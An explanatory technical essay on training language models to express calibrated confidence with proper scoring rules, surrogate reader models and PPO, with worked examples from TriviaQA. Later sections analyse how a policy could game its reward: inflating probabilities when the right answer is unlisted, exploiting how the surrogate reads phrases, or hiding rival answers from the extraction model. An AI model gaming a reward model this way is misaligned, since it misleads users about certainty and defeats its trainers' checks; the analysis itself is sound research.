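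Suppose a model answers 200 questions about which gene causes a disease, and is right on 90 of the 100 well-studied diseases and 30 of the 100 obscure ones. If it can't tell the two groups apart, it has to give every answer the same confidence, and the best choice is 120/200 = 60%. If it can tell them apart, it should state 90% for the well-studied diseases and 30% for the obscure ones. A model with complete information about the genes would state 100% throughout. Each of these confidences is the true probability given the information that the forecaster has.

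### Why the reward also pays for knowing more

The 60% forecasts and the 90/30 forecasts are both perfectly calibrated, but they don't earn the same score. Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, split the Brier score into parts that explain the difference in 1973. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Write $B$ for the average squared error, so that lower is better, and compare the forecaster's actual forecasts with two alternatives. The *recalibrated* forecasts replace each stated percentage with the share of claims at that percentage that were true. The *constant* forecast is the overall share of true claims. Then

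$$B_{\text{actual}} = \bigl[B_{\text{actual}} - B_{\text{recal}}\bigr] - \bigl[B_{\text{const}} - B_{\text{recal}}\bigr] + B_{\text{const}}$$

holds automatically, because the added terms cancel. The first bracket is the cost of miscalibration. The second is the *resolution*, which is what the forecaster gains by separating likelier claims from less likely ones. The final term, the *uncertainty*, is the error of someone who knows only the overall share. If the forecaster states $P_k$ for $n_k$ of $N$ claims, a share $o_k$ of those claims is true, and the overall share is $\bar o$, the formula becomes

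$$B_{\text{actual}} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k - P_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k - \bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score decomposes in the same way as the Brier score, except that the squared differences are replaced by the expected score lost by reporting a probability other than the true one. For the log score, this loss is the KL divergence.

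The next table applies this to the 200 gene answers, with each answer treated as a true-or-false claim. The uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in every row.

| Confidence in well-studied / obscure cases | Miscalibration | Resolution | Average squared error | Average log score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | −0.67 | 0 |
| 90% / 30% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.150 | −0.47 | 0 |
| 80% / 50% | 0.025 | 0.090 | 0.175 | −0.53 | 0.15 |
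| 99% / 80% | 0.129 | 0.090 | 0.279 | −0.83 | 0.295 |

The ECE doesn't distinguish between the top two rows, but both scores favour the forecasts that separate the groups. Holzmann and Eulert prove more generally that, with more information, the best available forecast scores at least as well as before, and strictly better unless the information leaves the forecast unchanged. The reward therefore increases when a model learns which of its claims are doubtful. It also increases when the model finds more right answers. If 80% of the claims were true instead of 60%, even a constant forecast of 80% would have an error of only 0.16.

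A calibrated forecast need not have a high score, as the constant 60% shows. A better score doesn't ensure a lower ECE either. If training moved a model from 60/60 to 80/50, its reward would rise, but its ECE would also rise, from 0 to 0.15. A user would still often be better off, because the new forecasts show her which answers are weaker. The 99/80 forecasts separate the same two groups but are so overconfident that they score worse than the constant. Bröcker warns that we can't say in general how a score will rank unreliable forecasts, even if one forecast draws on more information than the other.

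The model may also have information that its text leaves out. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) separates miscalibration from the information lost when a predictor reduces what it has to a single forecast. A language model that wrote "probably" for every claim would lose such information if it could tell its strong claims from its weak ones. Recalibrating the forecasts afterwards can't recover the information, because it gives the same new forecast to all the claims that shared the old one. Rewarding the text can recover it, because the policy gets a higher reward when it describes the strong and weak claims differently.

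One can estimate from published results how much of an improvement comes from calibration and how much from resolution. Damani and colleagues trained a model with the usual reward for correctness plus a Brier term applied to the model's stated confidence. On a modified version of HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, the model answered 62.1% of questions correctly, with an average squared error of 0.21 and an ECE of 0.03. A model trained on correctness alone answered 63.0% correctly, with an average squared error of 0.37 and an ECE of 0.37.

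Stating 62.1% for every answer would have given an error of 0.621 × 0.379 = 0.235, only about 0.025 higher than the error from the calibrated model's varied confidences. The comparison model's error was far above the 0.233 that a constant forecast would have given on its answers. Most of the gain on this dataset therefore came from removing overconfidence, and only a small part from telling right answers from wrong ones.

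### How hard each score punishes a confident error

The log and Brier scores both peak at the truth, but they treat extreme mistakes very differently. With two possible answers, the penalties are:

| Probability given to the correct answer | Log penalty | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.980 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.998 |
| 0% | ∞ | 1 |

A forecaster who lowers her probability for the correct answer from 1% to 0.1% adds 2.3 to her log penalty but less than 0.02 to her Brier penalty. The Brier penalty is never more than four times the penalty for a 50% forecast, while the log penalty has no upper limit.

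The reason becomes clearer if one returns to the user who can answer or refrain. A wrong answer still costs her 1, but let refraining cost $1-t$, so that she answers only if her confidence is above the threshold $t$. Compared with someone who knows the truth, she loses $1-t$ when she refrains although the claim is true, and $t$ when she answers although it is false. If the claim is true and the text gives it probability $p$, everyone with a threshold above $p$ refrains. Adding up their losses, with a weight $w(t)$ for each threshold, gives

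$$\int_p^1 (1-t)\,w(t)\,dt$$

If every threshold has a weight of 1, the total is $(1-p)^2/2$, half the Brier penalty. If the weight is $1/(t(1-t))$, the total is $-\log p$, the log penalty. Gneiting and Raftery draw on a 1989 theorem by Schervish showing that a broad class of proper scores for two outcomes have this form and differ only in their weights.

The Brier score thus gives all these users equal weight, while the log score gives a user with a 99% threshold about 25 times the weight of one with a 50% threshold. The same formula explains the Brier shortfall of 0.09 when a text states 90% for a claim with a 60% chance of being true. Users with thresholds between 60% and 90% answer when they should refrain, and each loses $t - 0.6$ on average. The sum of these losses over those thresholds is 0.045, and doubling it gives 0.09.

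The log score gives weight to the difference between 1% and 0.1%, which may matter a great deal to a doctor who needs to rule out a dangerous condition. But it also lets a single forecast outweigh all the others. Suppose the model with the gene answers stated 100% in the well-studied cases and 30% in the obscure ones. Its average squared error would be 0.155, much better than the 0.24 of a constant 60%. Its average log score would be minus infinity, because 10 of the 100 answers to which it assigned 100% are wrong.

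Band and colleagues don't use the log score in their evaluations because human and simulated readers sometimes give the correct answer a probability of zero, which would make the average infinite. They measure ECE instead, which is not the quantity that the training raises, and the 80/50 forecasts show that the two can move in opposite directions. In methods that also reward correct answers, an unbounded score can let a model earn more reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer.

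### Short of the best possible score

A limited model won't reach the maximum score, and its best-scoring forecasts can be badly calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common kinds of item and one measurement. The measurement is equally likely to fall anywhere from −3 to 1 for the first kind, and anywhere from −1 to 3 for the second. Between −1 and 1 both kinds are equally likely, and outside that range only one kind is possible. The true probability that an item is of the second kind therefore rises from 0 to 50% at −1, and from 50% to 100% at 1.

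Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps. The curve with the best log score is severely miscalibrated. At a measurement of 0.9, its forecast is well above 50%, although the two kinds are still equally common there. The method could also produce a constant forecast of 50%, which is perfectly calibrated but has a worse score. Optimizing the score favours the miscalibrated curve because, within this family of curves, the gain in resolution outweighs the loss in calibration.

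Logistic regression can't relabel its forecasts freely. The result of Błasiok and colleagues on gradual adjustments has an exact counterpart for relabelling of any kind. Forecasts are perfectly calibrated if and only if no relabelling would improve a strictly proper score. This follows from the definition of calibration, since the best label for any group of claims is the share of them that is true. A language model that writes out its confidence is less restricted than logistic regression, because it can relabel a claim by writing a different number.

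The relabelling test has to hold on new questions, but training raises the score on the training questions. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that image classifiers from around 2017 were poorly calibrated because developers fitted them so closely to small datasets that a good score in training no longer meant a good score on new data. Training on trivia carries a similar risk. For any question in the training set, the highest reward goes to a text that makes the reader certain of the correct answer. A policy that memorized those answers would learn to state them with full confidence, and it could then give equally confident answers to questions whose answers it hasn't learned.

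## How do trivia questions stand in for the questions users face?

Scoring a forecast requires a correct answer to compare it with. Ideally, that answer would come from the decision the text was meant to inform, such as a doctor's choice of treatment. But many decisions draw on several sources, which makes it hard to trace a result back to one text, and often nobody learns the correct answer.

Training on real outcomes would also require a prohibitive number of them. Band and colleagues trained for 1,500 steps of 512 paragraphs each, or about 768,000 graded paragraphs. The grades have to arrive quickly too, because PPO compares the policy with the recent version that wrote the text. If an outcome took a year, that version would be long out of date. The questions themselves are hard to collect, because training would need a realistic sample of what people ask language models, together with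 the questions they later face and the correct answers.

### From a trivia question to a graded paragraph

Band and colleagues get around this by working backwards. In their theory a user sends a query and meets a related question later, but in training they start with the question:

1. They take a question and its answer from TriviaQA, a dataset of trivia questions that Joshi and colleagues published in 2017.
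2. A commercial language model turns the question into an open-ended query of the form "Write a paragraph about ...".
3. The policy receives only this query and writes a paragraph.
4. The reader receives the original question and the paragraph, and returns a forecast.
5. The stored answer serves as the key, and the reward depends on the probability that the forecast gives it.

The test items were built in the same way, including the one about the boy in the apple barrel. The original question was presumably something like "In which classic book does a boy hide in a ship's barrel of apples?", and the stored answer is *Treasure Island*. The calibrated model's paragraph gave *Treasure Island* 75%, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%, *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* 5% and all other books 5%. If a reader adopts these probabilities as their forecast, the log score is log 0.75 = −0.29. If the probabilities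 of the top two books had been swapped, the score would have been log 0.15 = −1.90.

The procedure needs no new human labels, and it would work with any other list of questions and short answers. Band and colleagues divided 73,000 TriviaQA pairs at random:

| Pairs | Use |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | Fine-tuning the starting model to express confidence |
| 20,000 | Training the surrogate reader, the small model that supplies forecasts during reinforcement learning |
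| 40,000 | Reinforcement learning |
| 3,000 | Developing prompts, monitoring the reward and choosing the final model (1,000 each) |

Of the three large sets, only the 40,000 pairs are used to reward the policy for agreeing with the stored answers. Fine-tuning uses only the queries. For each query, the original Llama model wrote eight paragraphs, and Claude 2 summarized them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. The surrogate reader's pairs train it to interpret a paragraph, whether or not the paragraph is true.

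Training used 768,000 paragraphs for 40,000 queries, so the policy trained on each query about 19 times and could have memorized the answers. To guard against this, Band and colleagues took the five saved versions of the policy with the highest reward on 1,000 separate questions, then kept the one with the lowest ECE on another 1,000. This would expose a policy that did well only on its training questions, but not one that did well only on trivia, because the separate questions were trivia too.

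### One question per paragraph

In the theory, the later question could be about anything connected with the query. In training, it is always the question used to make the query, and the paragraph almost always answers it. Training therefore gives a direct signal about the paragraph's central claim but never checks the rest.

The comparison model, trained on correctness alone, correctly named *Treasure Island* but got details of the plot wrong. It wrote that Jim Hawkins lives in an inn on an island off the English coast, and that he escapes with the treasure when pirates attack the ship. In the novel, the inn is on the mainland and the pirates are already aboard as members of the crew. A grade based on the title gives this paragraph full marks. The decision-based reward can also miss these errors, because a reader who wants only the title will usually make the same forecast whatever the paragraph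 says about the plot.

The calibrated model can also give unreliable probabilities for side claims. Asked about the periods when most plants don't grow continuously, it correctly named dormancy, but then gave a 50% chance each to dormancy lasting several months and several years. For the many plants that rest over winter, dormancy lasts months. The stored answer was "dormant", so these percentages would not have affected the reward.

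Training still affects side claims indirectly. Since the reward applies to the whole paragraph, a good score makes every sentence in it more probable, including false ones. Over many paragraphs this effect should largely cancel out, unless the side claims vary with the quality of the central answer. The KL penalty also covers every word, so it keeps side claims close to what the starting model would write. Their stated confidence therefore comes mainly from the fine-tuning stage, where a claim that appeared in six of eight sampled paragraphs might get 75%. That number measures how consistently the model repeats a claim, which can be high even when the claim is false.

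Reinforcement learning corrects the confidence of side claims only if what it teaches about central claims generalizes. Suppose the starting model states 90% confidence in claims that are true 70% of the time, whether they are central or side claims. The reward teaches it to state 70% for central claims. The model may learn that it is overconfident in general, in which case it should lower its confidence in side claims too, or it may learn only how to phrase the sentence that answers the query and leave side claims at 90%. Both policies earn the same reward, so training doesn't require the broader lesson, though one can hope for it because the same weights produce both kinds of sentence.

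Band and colleagues tested this by checking individual claims in biographies. Reinforcement learning lowered the ECE from 0.301 to 0.266, which suggests that some of what the model learned carried over. The error was still far above the 0.108 for trivia answers, but biographies are also a new task for the model, so the gap can't be attributed to side claims alone. Results from *UNCLE* are another reason not to assume such transfer. When prompted to express uncertainty, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 86.7 for factual accuracy in short answers but 75.3 in long ones, and the other models listed also scored lower in long answers.

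### What trivia leaves out

Trivia questions have short, settled answers. Research on calibration often requires settled answers. For example, *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every question has a well-defined set of correct answers. When the answer is settled, the only uncertainty is about what the model knows. A patient who asks whether an operation will relieve her pain also faces uncertainty that more reading would not remove, and training on trivia gives the model no practice at expressing it.

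The answer to a medical or legal question often depends on the details of a case. For example, a patient's other conditions affect whether they should stop taking a drug before surgery, and where the parties signed a contract affects whether a clause is enforceable. Trivia questions contain no such details. Band and colleagues also tested their model on science and biomedical questions, but these had short answers too, and they did not test it on legal questions.

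A model may also remain just as confident in a field it knows less well. The calibrated model's accuracy fell from 65% on trivia to 39% on biomedical questions. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, the reported ECEs imply that its average confidence fell only from about 76% to 73%.

The log score rewards only the probability given to the answer stored in the key, even when that answer is wrong. If the mistake is arbitrary, the policy can't predict it and gains nothing by taking probability away from the right answer. Predictable mistakes do more harm, because if the key often repeats a popular misconception, the policy scores higher by giving that misconception some probability.

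Even a correct answer key can cause problems if it accepts only one wording. When asked for the term for elements with properties of both metals and nonmetals, the calibrated model gave "metalloids" 70%, "semimetals" 20% and "semiconductors" 10%. The stored answer is "metalloids", but some writers use "semimetals" as a synonym. The score is log 0.7 = −0.36 if the reader treats the two terms as competing answers, but would be log 0.9 = −0.11 if they were counted together. It may be fair to penalize the paragraph for presenting two names as alternatives, but the lower score doesn't measure how well the model knows the chemistry.

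Contested questions are harder still. Suppose 60% of specialists recommend one drug as the first treatment for a condition and 40% recommend another. If the answer key always records the majority view, a text earns the highest reward by making the reader certain of that view. The policy would learn to predict the answer key and would present an unresolved dispute as settled. Leaving such questions out avoids this but gives the policy no training in how to write about them.

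Band and colleagues acknowledge that their trivia questions are only a proxy for the questions people face when making decisions, and suggest that future work assemble a more representative set. Better coverage of medicine or law would help with the difference in subject matter, but it wouldn't provide grades for side claims or answers to questions that have no agreed answer.

### A grade for every sentence

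Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, train a model to add a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence it writes. A language model that acts as judge compares the sentence with retrieved evidence and rates its factual accuracy on the same scale. After dividing both numbers by 10, the core of the reward for $n$ sentences is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[f_i \log c_i + (1-f_i)\log(1-c_i)\bigr]$$

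where $c_i$ is the stated confidence and $f_i$ is the judge's rating (here $f$ is not the reader). For a given rating, the reward is highest when the two match.

Side claims get a direct training signal, and the prompts are closer to real use because they concern 7,919 people, things and other entities that appeared in conversations between users and chatbots. On biographies, which weren't in the training, a trained version of Llama 3 8B had a calibration error of 11.1%, while the original model had an error of 24.1% when it was only prompted for confidences. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their method with Band and colleagues' because confidence in ordinary prose is hard to compare automatically, so the study doesn't show which kind of supervision works better.

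The judge is the main expense. Zhang and colleagues found it too expensive to have GPT-4o label sentences throughout this kind of training, so they used a copy of the model being trained. Evidence helps the copy judge sentences, but it may misread that evidence in the same way as the original. Because a rating of 0.6 can describe a sentence that is partly right, a stated confidence of 60% need not mean a 60% chance that the sentence is true.

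The formula also gives every sentence equal weight, whether or not a reader needs it. It gives the maximum score to a false sentence with a confidence of 0, whereas Band and colleagues' reward requires the text to give the right answer some probability. Zhang and colleagues add rewards for informativeness and correct format, and report that the trained models' answers stayed as long and as accurate as before. Methods that reward factual accuracy without stated confidence need similar precautions. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a method that checks each small claim against retrieved evidence and adds reward terms for detail and relevance to prevent overly short responses.

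### Several questions for each text

One could keep the reader and ask more questions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From General to Targeted Rewards*, used GPT-4o mini to write 9,271 prompts in 40 subject areas and 156,506 true-or-false questions about them, about 17 per prompt. A stronger model reads each response and answers the questions from it, and the reward is the share of questions it answers correctly. On a separate benchmark of human-written questions, training on this reward raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 25.0 to 30.1, while training on a language model's general verdict lowered it to 23.4.

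This comes closer to the original theory, in which a user may need any of several facts from a text. But because a language model wrote the answer key, the model's errors become training targets. The reward also doesn't use probabilities, so telling the reader which claims are doubtful does not raise a text's reward.

An average log score could replace the share of correct answers, but the questions would have to change as well. Guo, Wu and colleagues deliberately made "true" the right answer to most of them. If 95% of the statements were true, a text that led the reader to give every statement a 95% probability of being true would get an average log score of −0.20 without helping the reader tell which ones are false. A useful set would need many more false statements that sound plausible.

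### Questions that later events settle

Later events determine the answers to forecasting questions. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model gives the probability of an event and is rewarded according to the Brier score once the outcome is known. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) increases the supply to about 50,000 questions, many with a short free-form answer instead of yes or no. This training can improve calibration on new questions. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), models trained with any of several proper scores had a lower Brier score and ECE than the original model on 965 held-out questions.

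This supervision covers uncertainty about the world as well as gaps in the model's knowledge. It can also use some disputed questions that have no answer key yet. For example, experts may disagree about whether a drug will win approval by June, but the answer will be known in June.

Forecasts of real events can't be graded until the events happen, and a single outcome reveals little about whether a forecast was right. *AlphaBet* (2026) gets more grades from each question by scoring forecasts made on several dates, although they all depend on the same outcome. Researchers can avoid the wait by using questions that events have already settled, but *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that the model may have seen the answers in its earlier training data. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses live questions instead and rewards the model after the events. The model's accuracy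 generally improved over eight consecutive days of training.

Repeated training on the same outcomes risks memorization, as training on trivia does. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that long training can push forecasts towards 0% or 100% and suggests stopping early.

These forecasting methods score the probability a model states for a single event. To train a model to write paragraphs this way, one would have to ask it for a text about, say, a company's prospects, have a reader use the text to forecast several later events, and score those forecasts once the outcomes were known.

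## How does a trained reader stand in for the user, and how is the reward computed?

A reader has to turn each paragraph into a forecast before the log score can be computed. At one minute each, 768,000 readings would take people 12,800 hours, and training would have to wait for them at every step. Band and colleagues instead use a simulated reader, Claude 2 prompted to give a forecast. Hundreds of thousands of calls to a large commercial model would still be expensive, so they collect its forecasts for only 20,000 paragraphs and train two smaller models to imitate them. Together, the two models form the surrogate reader used to grade the policy.

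### Building the reader

The whole procedure runs in this order:

1. The program draws a question, its stored answer and the matching query from the 20,000 TriviaQA pairs set aside for the reader.
2. The starting model writes a paragraph for the query.
3. Claude receives the question and the paragraph, with an instruction to ignore what it already knows about the answer. One prompt asks it to list the answers that the paragraph offers, and another asks for the probability of each.
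4. The program saves the list as a training example for the first small model, *ExtractAnswers*.
5. It saves each listed answer, with its probability, as a training example for the second small model, *ForecastProbs*. It adds one more example, which pairs the stored answer with the probability that Claude's forecast gave it.
6. After going through the pairs, the researchers fine-tune both models on the saved examples.
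7. PPO trains the policy, beginning from the starting model, with the two small models as its reader.

One of the paper's test prompts, adapted from a clue in the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, illustrates these examples. The question was what Hiram Percy Maxim, who invented the car muffler, invented for guns. The calibrated model's paragraph gave 50% to the Maxim gun, 25% to the silencer and 25% to the machine gun. From a paragraph like this one, ExtractAnswers would learn to write "Maxim gun; silencer; machine gun". ForecastProbs would learn to return 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 for those answers, and 0.25 for the stored answer, "a silencer".

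The extra example for the stored answer looks redundant here, and the paper doesn't explain it. It probably trains ForecastProbs to handle stored answers that the paragraph words differently or leaves out, which matters because the reward depends on the probability of that exact answer.

A single classifier couldn't do the job, because it would need one output for every possible string of words. Splitting the work avoids this. ExtractAnswers narrows the possibilities to a short list, and ForecastProbs rates one answer at a time. If Claude gave an answer probability $p$ and ForecastProbs gives it $s$, the training loss is

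$$-p\log s-(1-p)\log(1-s)$$

which is lowest at $s=p$. ForecastProbs therefore learns from a proper score too, except that the target is Claude's forecast instead of the truth.

ForecastProbs begins as a copy of the starting model, a version of Llama 2 7B that already writes confidence statements. ExtractAnswers is a smaller model, RedPajama 3B, because five models had to fit in the memory of one machine with eight GPUs: the policy, its frozen reference copy, both readers and another model that PPO needs.

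Band and colleagues expected small models to be good enough because reading is much easier than knowing the answer. When a paragraph lists candidates with percentages, the reader mostly has to copy them out. Forecasting is harder when a paragraph contains a hedge such as "I believe", or when its candidates overlap. The paragraph on Maxim, for example, splits its probability between the machine gun and the Maxim gun, which is a machine gun.

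### Why the policy needs reinforcement learning

Training a policy directly, by calculating how each of its weights affects the score, works if the policy outputs probabilities but not if it outputs text, even when the reader is a neural network. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) describe a model that routes court communications to the right office by returning a probability for each option on a given list. They note that when the correct options are known, applying a proper scoring rule directly leads to the same optimum as reinforcement learning, but without its noise.

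In decision-based reinforcement learning, the reader bases its forecast on text written by the policy. A small change to the policy's weights might raise its probability of writing "70%" from 0.40 to 0.41, but the reader still receives either "70%" or some other figure. The forecast for any given text therefore doesn't change smoothly with the weights, so no derivative can be passed back from the reader to the policy.

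The *average* reward does change smoothly, because the probability of each text does. Write $R(z)$ for the reward of text $z$ and $\nabla$ for the derivative with respect to the policy's weights. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$,

$$\nabla \sum_z \pi(z\mid q)\,R(z)=\sum_z R(z)\,\nabla\pi(z\mid q)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\bigl[R(z)\,\nabla\log\pi(z\mid q)\bigr]$$

Computing the right-hand side requires only sampled texts, their rewards and the policy's probabilities, so the reader can be a black box that returns a number. PPO uses a more conservative version of this estimate that compares each reward with the one a separate *value model* predicted.

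The reward is noisy. For the earlier claim that is true 60% of the time, a text that gives it 90% scores 0.31 lower on average than one that gives it 60%. But the scores of the 90% text have a standard deviation of about 1.1, because they depend on whether the claim is true in each case. With only a handful of texts, those that give 90% can easily score higher on average. Band and colleagues used 512 texts per step, more than the default in their PPO program, and report that this made training more stable.

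### The full reward

Because ForecastProbs rates each answer separately, nothing forces its probabilities to add up to 100%. The reward therefore has more parts than the plain log score. With $\tilde f$ for the surrogate reader's forecast, it is

$$R=\log \tilde f(x,z)_y\;-\;\lambda\,\Bigl|1-\sum_{y'}\tilde f(x,z)_{y'}\Bigr|\;+\;C$$

The sum runs over the answers that ExtractAnswers lists, and every other answer has a probability of 0. Both $\lambda$ and $C$ are 5. If the correct answer's probability is below 0.0001, the program uses 0.0001 in the logarithm, so the reward never becomes minus infinity.

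The table gives some examples. In all but the last row, the listed probabilities add up to 100%.

| Reader's probability for the correct answer | Log term | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 5.00 |
| 70% (HEXA in the paragraph on Tay-Sachs disease) | −0.36 | 4.64 |
| 25% (the silencer) | −1.39 | 3.61 |
| 10% (the Rag GTPases) | −2.30 | 2.70 |
| 0%, because the reader is certain of a wrong answer | −9.21 | −4.21 |
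| 0%, because the text offers no answer at all | −9.21 | −9.21 |

The bottom row includes the penalty of 5 for a forecast that adds up to 0, so a refusal earns less than a confidently wrong answer. This pushes the policy to offer candidates even when it has little basis for choosing among them, although a refusal would often harm a user less than a confident error.

The reader's weights stay fixed during PPO, so the penalty trains only the policy, which learns to write paragraphs that lead the reader to give probabilities totaling 100%. A paragraph that called both HEXA and GAA "very likely" might lead ForecastProbs to give each of them 70%, for a total of 140% and a penalty of 2. Clear percentages that add up to 100 avoid the penalty, and Band and colleagues report that forecasts became normalized in training.

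### Why λ must be large enough

The log score stops being proper if a forecast can give every answer 100%. Band and colleagues prove that any $\lambda$ above 1 restores strict propriety.

Let $q$ be the true probabilities and $Z$ the total of the forecast. Dividing the forecast by $Z$ gives probabilities $r$ that add up to 1. The true probabilities then beat the forecast, in expected reward, by

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,r)\;-\;\log Z\;+\;\lambda\,|1-Z|$$

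The constant $C$ has cancelled out. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is 0 only if $r=q$. The rest depends on the total:

- If $Z=1$, the other terms vanish, and the formula is the shortfall of the ordinary log score.
- If $Z<1$, both $-\log Z$ and the penalty are positive.
- If $Z>1$, the forecast gains $\log Z$ from its inflated probabilities but pays $\lambda(Z-1)$. Since $\log Z$ is less than $Z-1$, a $\lambda$ of 1 or more makes the penalty larger than the gain.

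If $\lambda$ is too small, an overconfident forecast can score higher than an honest one. Suppose two answers are equally likely and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Ignoring $C$, the honest forecast of 50% each scores log 0.5 = −0.69, while giving both answers 100% scores 0 − 0.5 = −0.50. With the researchers' choice of $\lambda = 5$, giving both 100% scores −5.

The floor of 0.0001 isn't part of the theorem. With two possible answers it hardly matters, because it rewards false certainty only for claims that are already more than about 99.97% likely. It matters more when the correct answer isn't on the list.

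### When the text doesn't name the right answer

The theorem assumes that the forecast can give some probability to every possible answer, but the surrogate reader gives probability only to the answers that ExtractAnswers lists. The paper doesn't discuss the consequence, but it follows from the formula.

Imagine a question for which the policy's knowledge supports answer A with 50% and answer B with 20%. The remaining 30% belongs to answers that the policy can't name, perhaps because it never learned them. If the text gives A the probability $a$ and B the probability $b$, the expected reward is

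$$0.5\log a+0.2\log b+0.3\log 0.0001-5\,|1-a-b|+5$$

Nothing the text says about A and B changes the third term. Raising $a$ and $b$ together improves the first two terms and shrinks the penalty until the total reaches 100%. The best split then keeps the ratio of 5 to 2, which gives 5/7 for A and 2/7 for B:

| Stated for A and B | Log terms | Penalty | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 20% | −3.43 | 1.50 | 0.07 |
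| 71% and 29% | −3.18 | 0 | 1.82 |

The reward therefore favours stating 71% for an answer that is right half the time. Most of the difference comes from the penalty, but the log terms alone would also favour the inflated figures.

The effect is stronger when a paragraph gives only one candidate answer. If it assigns that answer a calibrated 60% probability, its expected reward is −0.99. If it states the same answer with certainty, its expected reward is 1.32.

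The policy can reduce the overstatement by naming more of the answers that could be true. If 10 of the missing 30 points belong to an answer C that the policy can name, adding C changes the figures that maximize expected reward to 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%, which are closer to the true 50%, 20% and 10%. Adding C also raises the maximum expected reward by 0.62, so the reward encourages long lists of candidates.

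Another remedy is to include a catch-all answer, like the "a 5% chance it is another book" in the calibrated model's paragraph about the boy in the apple barrel. For this to help, ExtractAnswers would have to list "another book" as an answer, and the program would have to credit its probability whenever the right book was missing from the list. In the example with A and B, the best text would then state 50% for A, 20% for B and 30% for "another answer", with an expected reward of 3.97.

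If the catch-all appeared on the list but never earned credit, the policy would score higher by dropping it and dividing its probability among the named answers. If ExtractAnswers left it off the list, the policy would lose reward for being honest. The probabilities in the paragraph about the apple barrel would total 95%, and its reward would fall from 4.71 to 4.46. Antunes and colleagues address this problem explicitly by allowing "none of these" as an option with its own probability.

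The paper doesn't specify how the surrogate reader treats a catch-all. That depends on the prompts in the released code and on what the two models learned from Claude's forecasts. Anyone can test the models, since Tatsu Lab, the Stanford group behind the work, has published both on Hugging Face.

The paper prints eight answers by the calibrated model to prompts made from quiz or exam questions, and they offer a little evidence. Three name a single answer without a percentage, and the other five give several candidates whose percentages add up to 100. Only one of those five allows for an unnamed answer. None gives a single candidate with a figure such as 60%, which the reward would penalize. But eight is a small sample, and the policy could have learned these patterns in fine-tuning, from summaries that split 100% among the claims in the sampled paragraphs.

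The size of the distortion depends on how often the right answer is missing from the list, which the paper doesn't report. Missing answers may be rare on familiar trivia but are probably more common on biomedical questions, where a small model often won't know the right term.

### The training run

PPO ran on the 40,000 pairs reserved for it, with these main settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
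| Steps | 1,500 |
| Paragraphs per step | 512, used for one round of updates |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 |
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 0.1 |
| Sampling temperature | 0.7 |
| Saved versions | one every 20 steps |

The sampling temperature controls how varied the paragraphs are. A value below the usual 1.0 makes the policy sample high-probability words more often. Band and colleagues tried a wide range of learning rates and KL coefficients before settling on these values.

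The comparison model was trained in a similar loop, but on correctness alone, and the researchers tuned it over the same ranges. Its reward came from a single model that predicted whether a paragraph gave the right answer. Claude had labeled the paragraphs for that model and could see the stored answer, so it only had to check whether each paragraph contained that answer.

### How a policy could exploit its reader

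The policy makes hundreds of thousands of attempts to raise one fixed reader's score. It over-optimizes when it learns to do so in ways that don't carry over to other readers.

The policy could exploit the surrogate without appearing to cheat, by learning how the surrogate interprets particular phrases. If ForecastProbs took "most likely" to mean 95%, the policy would get the highest reward by using the phrase for claims that are true 95% of the time, whatever people take it to mean. The risk is smaller for percentages, which make up many of the calibrated model's confidence statements. Experiments with human readers are needed to test whether people read the texts as the surrogate does.

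The split into two models also leaves a possible loophole. A paragraph might call two rival answers almost certain, so that ForecastProbs gives 95% to each. If ExtractAnswers lists both, the total is 190% and the reward is at most 0.45. But an oddly built sentence might make ExtractAnswers miss one of them. By the paper's definition, the missing answer then has a probability of 0. If the program queried ForecastProbs about the stored answer anyway, the reward could reach 4.70 whichever of the two was correct. The policy could then learn to assert rival answers in a way that hides all but one from ExtractAnswers. There is no evidence that this happened, but it is the kind of exploit the defences have to prevent.

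The standard defence is the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the starting model. This suits the reader, which learned from that model's paragraphs and is most reliable on similar texts. At a coefficient of 0.1, the penalty is moderate. A trick that turned a confident error into a 70% forecast for the right answer would raise the reward from −4.21 to 4.64, a gain of 8.85. In a paragraph of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), the penalty would cancel that gain only if the policy had made each token about 1.6 times as probable, on average, as the starting model did. A trick that depends on a few unusual phrases could incur a much smaller penalty.

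Band and colleagues also write that the constant $C$ reduces reward hacking, but they give no reason or measurements. The claim is puzzling because adding 5 to every reward doesn't change the ranking of texts, and once the value model's predictions include the extra 5, PPO's comparisons are the same as before.

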